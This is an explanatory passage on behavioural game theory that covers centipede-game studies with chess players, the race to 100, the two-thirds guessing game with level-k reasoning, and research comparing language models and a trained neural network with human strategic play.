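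Chess players might be expected to do better because they practise reasoning backwards. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had highly ranked players play the centipede game and found that 69% stopped immediately, including all 26 Grandmasters who moved first. In a separate laboratory experiment, chess players stopped immediately less often against students than against each other. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that play depends on a player's own rationality and on how rational the player thinks the opponent is.

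Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, then repeated the experiment with 206 players at two American chess tournaments, using the payoffs in the table above and following the earlier design as closely as they could. Only 3.9% of first movers stopped at once, and none of the 16 Grandmasters did. Nearly 45% of the games reached turn 5. Of the players who reached turn 6, 37% passed, which was certain to cost them \$64.

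Levitt and colleagues also tested whether these people could reason backwards. In their race to 100, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins \$10. A player who reaches 90 is sure to win, because the opponent can't reach 100 and must leave a total between 91 and 99. By the same logic, a player who reaches 80 can always reach 90, and so on down to 10. The second player can therefore always win by bringing the total to each multiple of 10 in turn. This strategy works whatever the opponent believes and whether or not the players like each other, so the race is a cleaner test of backward reasoning than the centipede game.

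In 57% of pairs, one player reached 10 and played perfectly from there. In a second version, players could choose numbers from 1 to 10, which makes the winning totals 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89. Only 12.6% of pairs solved this version on the first move, and nearly two thirds didn't solve it until the total was 78 or more. Someone who can do backward induction in one game may fail to notice that it also applies to a game that differs only in the largest number allowed.

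Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped at turn 1. Players who showed no skill in the races passed at about the same high rate. So at least in this group, an inability to reason backwards can't be why people passed.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The gap between 26 out of 26 Grandmasters and 0 out of 16 is far too big to be chance, and skill can't explain it because both groups were highly skilled. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players are used to cooperating. They sometimes agree in advance to draw when it suits both, or to share the prize money. One Grandmaster, who guessed he was playing another chess player, said "this man is my friend. I can trust him" and went on to the last turn. But the players in the earlier study presumably had similar habits.

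A more promising explanation is that the two groups expected different things of each other. A first mover should stop only if he is at least 86% sure that the other player will stop at turn 2. A Grandmaster who is certain of that should take the \$4. One who thinks his opponent will probably pass should pass, and in the later experiment he would have been right to, because first movers who passed earned \$44.85 on average. Both groups may have been choosing well given what they expected, but we can't infer those expectations from their choices alone, so this explanation remains a guess.

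It also doesn't account for everyone in the first study. If second movers there had stopped as often as first movers did, 69% of the time, a first mover who passed once and then stopped would have averaged $0.69 \times 2 + 0.31 \times 16 = \$6.34$. On that assumption, the people who followed the theory gave up money.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

A clever choice depends on how clever the other players are, and this is easiest to see in a game without turns. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize.

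The average can't be above 100, so two thirds of it can't be above 66.7, and nobody should pick a higher number. If everyone knows that, nobody should pick a number above 44.4, then 29.6, and so on. This repeated deletion, the same kind that finds rationalizable strategies, leaves only 0. If everyone picks 0, two thirds of the average is also 0, so everyone is right.

When Rosemarie Nagel ran this experiment in the 1990s, the average first guess was about 37, so the winning number was between 24 and 25 and a guess of 0 would have lost.

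Nagel's results fit the idea, already met with focal points, that people reason about each other in a limited number of steps. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player picks without thinking about the others, and such guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that the others are level 0 and picks two thirds of 50. A level-2 player assumes that the others are level 1, and so on, so that a level-$k$ player picks

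$$50 \times \left(\tfrac23\right)^k$$

This gives 33, 22 and 15 for the first three levels. Many guesses in Nagel's experiment were near 33 and 22.

Suppose a group consists of 20% level-0 players, 40% level 1, 30% level 2 and 10% level 3. Its average guess will be about 31.5, so the best guess is 21. An exceptionally able player who knows the group should pick 21, but should pick 0 in a room full of game theorists who all trust one another's reasoning. To predict his choice, we need to know what he thinks of the other players. From his ability alone, we can infer only that he will probably be close to the right answer for the group he is in.

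With only two players, the best choice no longer depends on guessing what the other person will do. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so 0 can't lose. The race to 100 differs from the centipede game in the same way. Even so, Brit Grosskopf and Nagel found that most people don't pick 0, including most of the professional economists and psychologists they tested. People seem to treat the two-player game like the larger one, where they have to guess how others think.

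### Language models and the guessing game

Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) repeated the classic guessing experiments with language models, describing a different group of opponents each time. Most of the models, with the exception of Meta's Llama, picked lower numbers than people had, closer to equilibrium, and adjusted their guesses to the opponents' described sophistication.

Equilibrium predicts these models' guesses better than it predicts people's, but a model that adjusts to its opponents won't pick 0 unless it thinks they will too. All the models failed to play the winning strategy in the two-player game, where the opponent's skill doesn't matter. Apparently they had learned how the well-known version of the game works but couldn't work out a small variation on it. These models were available by early 2025, and stronger ones may well find the two-player answer.

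### Theories against a trained network

Centipede games and guessing games are unusual because theorists designed them so that equilibrium play would conflict with common sense. Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary games. They collected over 90,000 decisions that people made in more than 2,400 computer-generated two-player games, to see how people play a game the first time they see it, before they can learn from the results.

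A neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour did. Maia had likewise predicted club players' chess moves more accurately than Stockfish. The network couldn't have done better if the theories had missed only random variation, so people must depart from them in regular ways.

To find out what the network had learned, Zhu and colleagues modified it into a simpler model they could interpret. The results suggested that no single level of reasoning describes a person. How well people reasoned about the other player, and how well they responded to what they expected, depended heavily on how complicated the game was. The chess players who solved one race to 100 but not the other fit that pattern.
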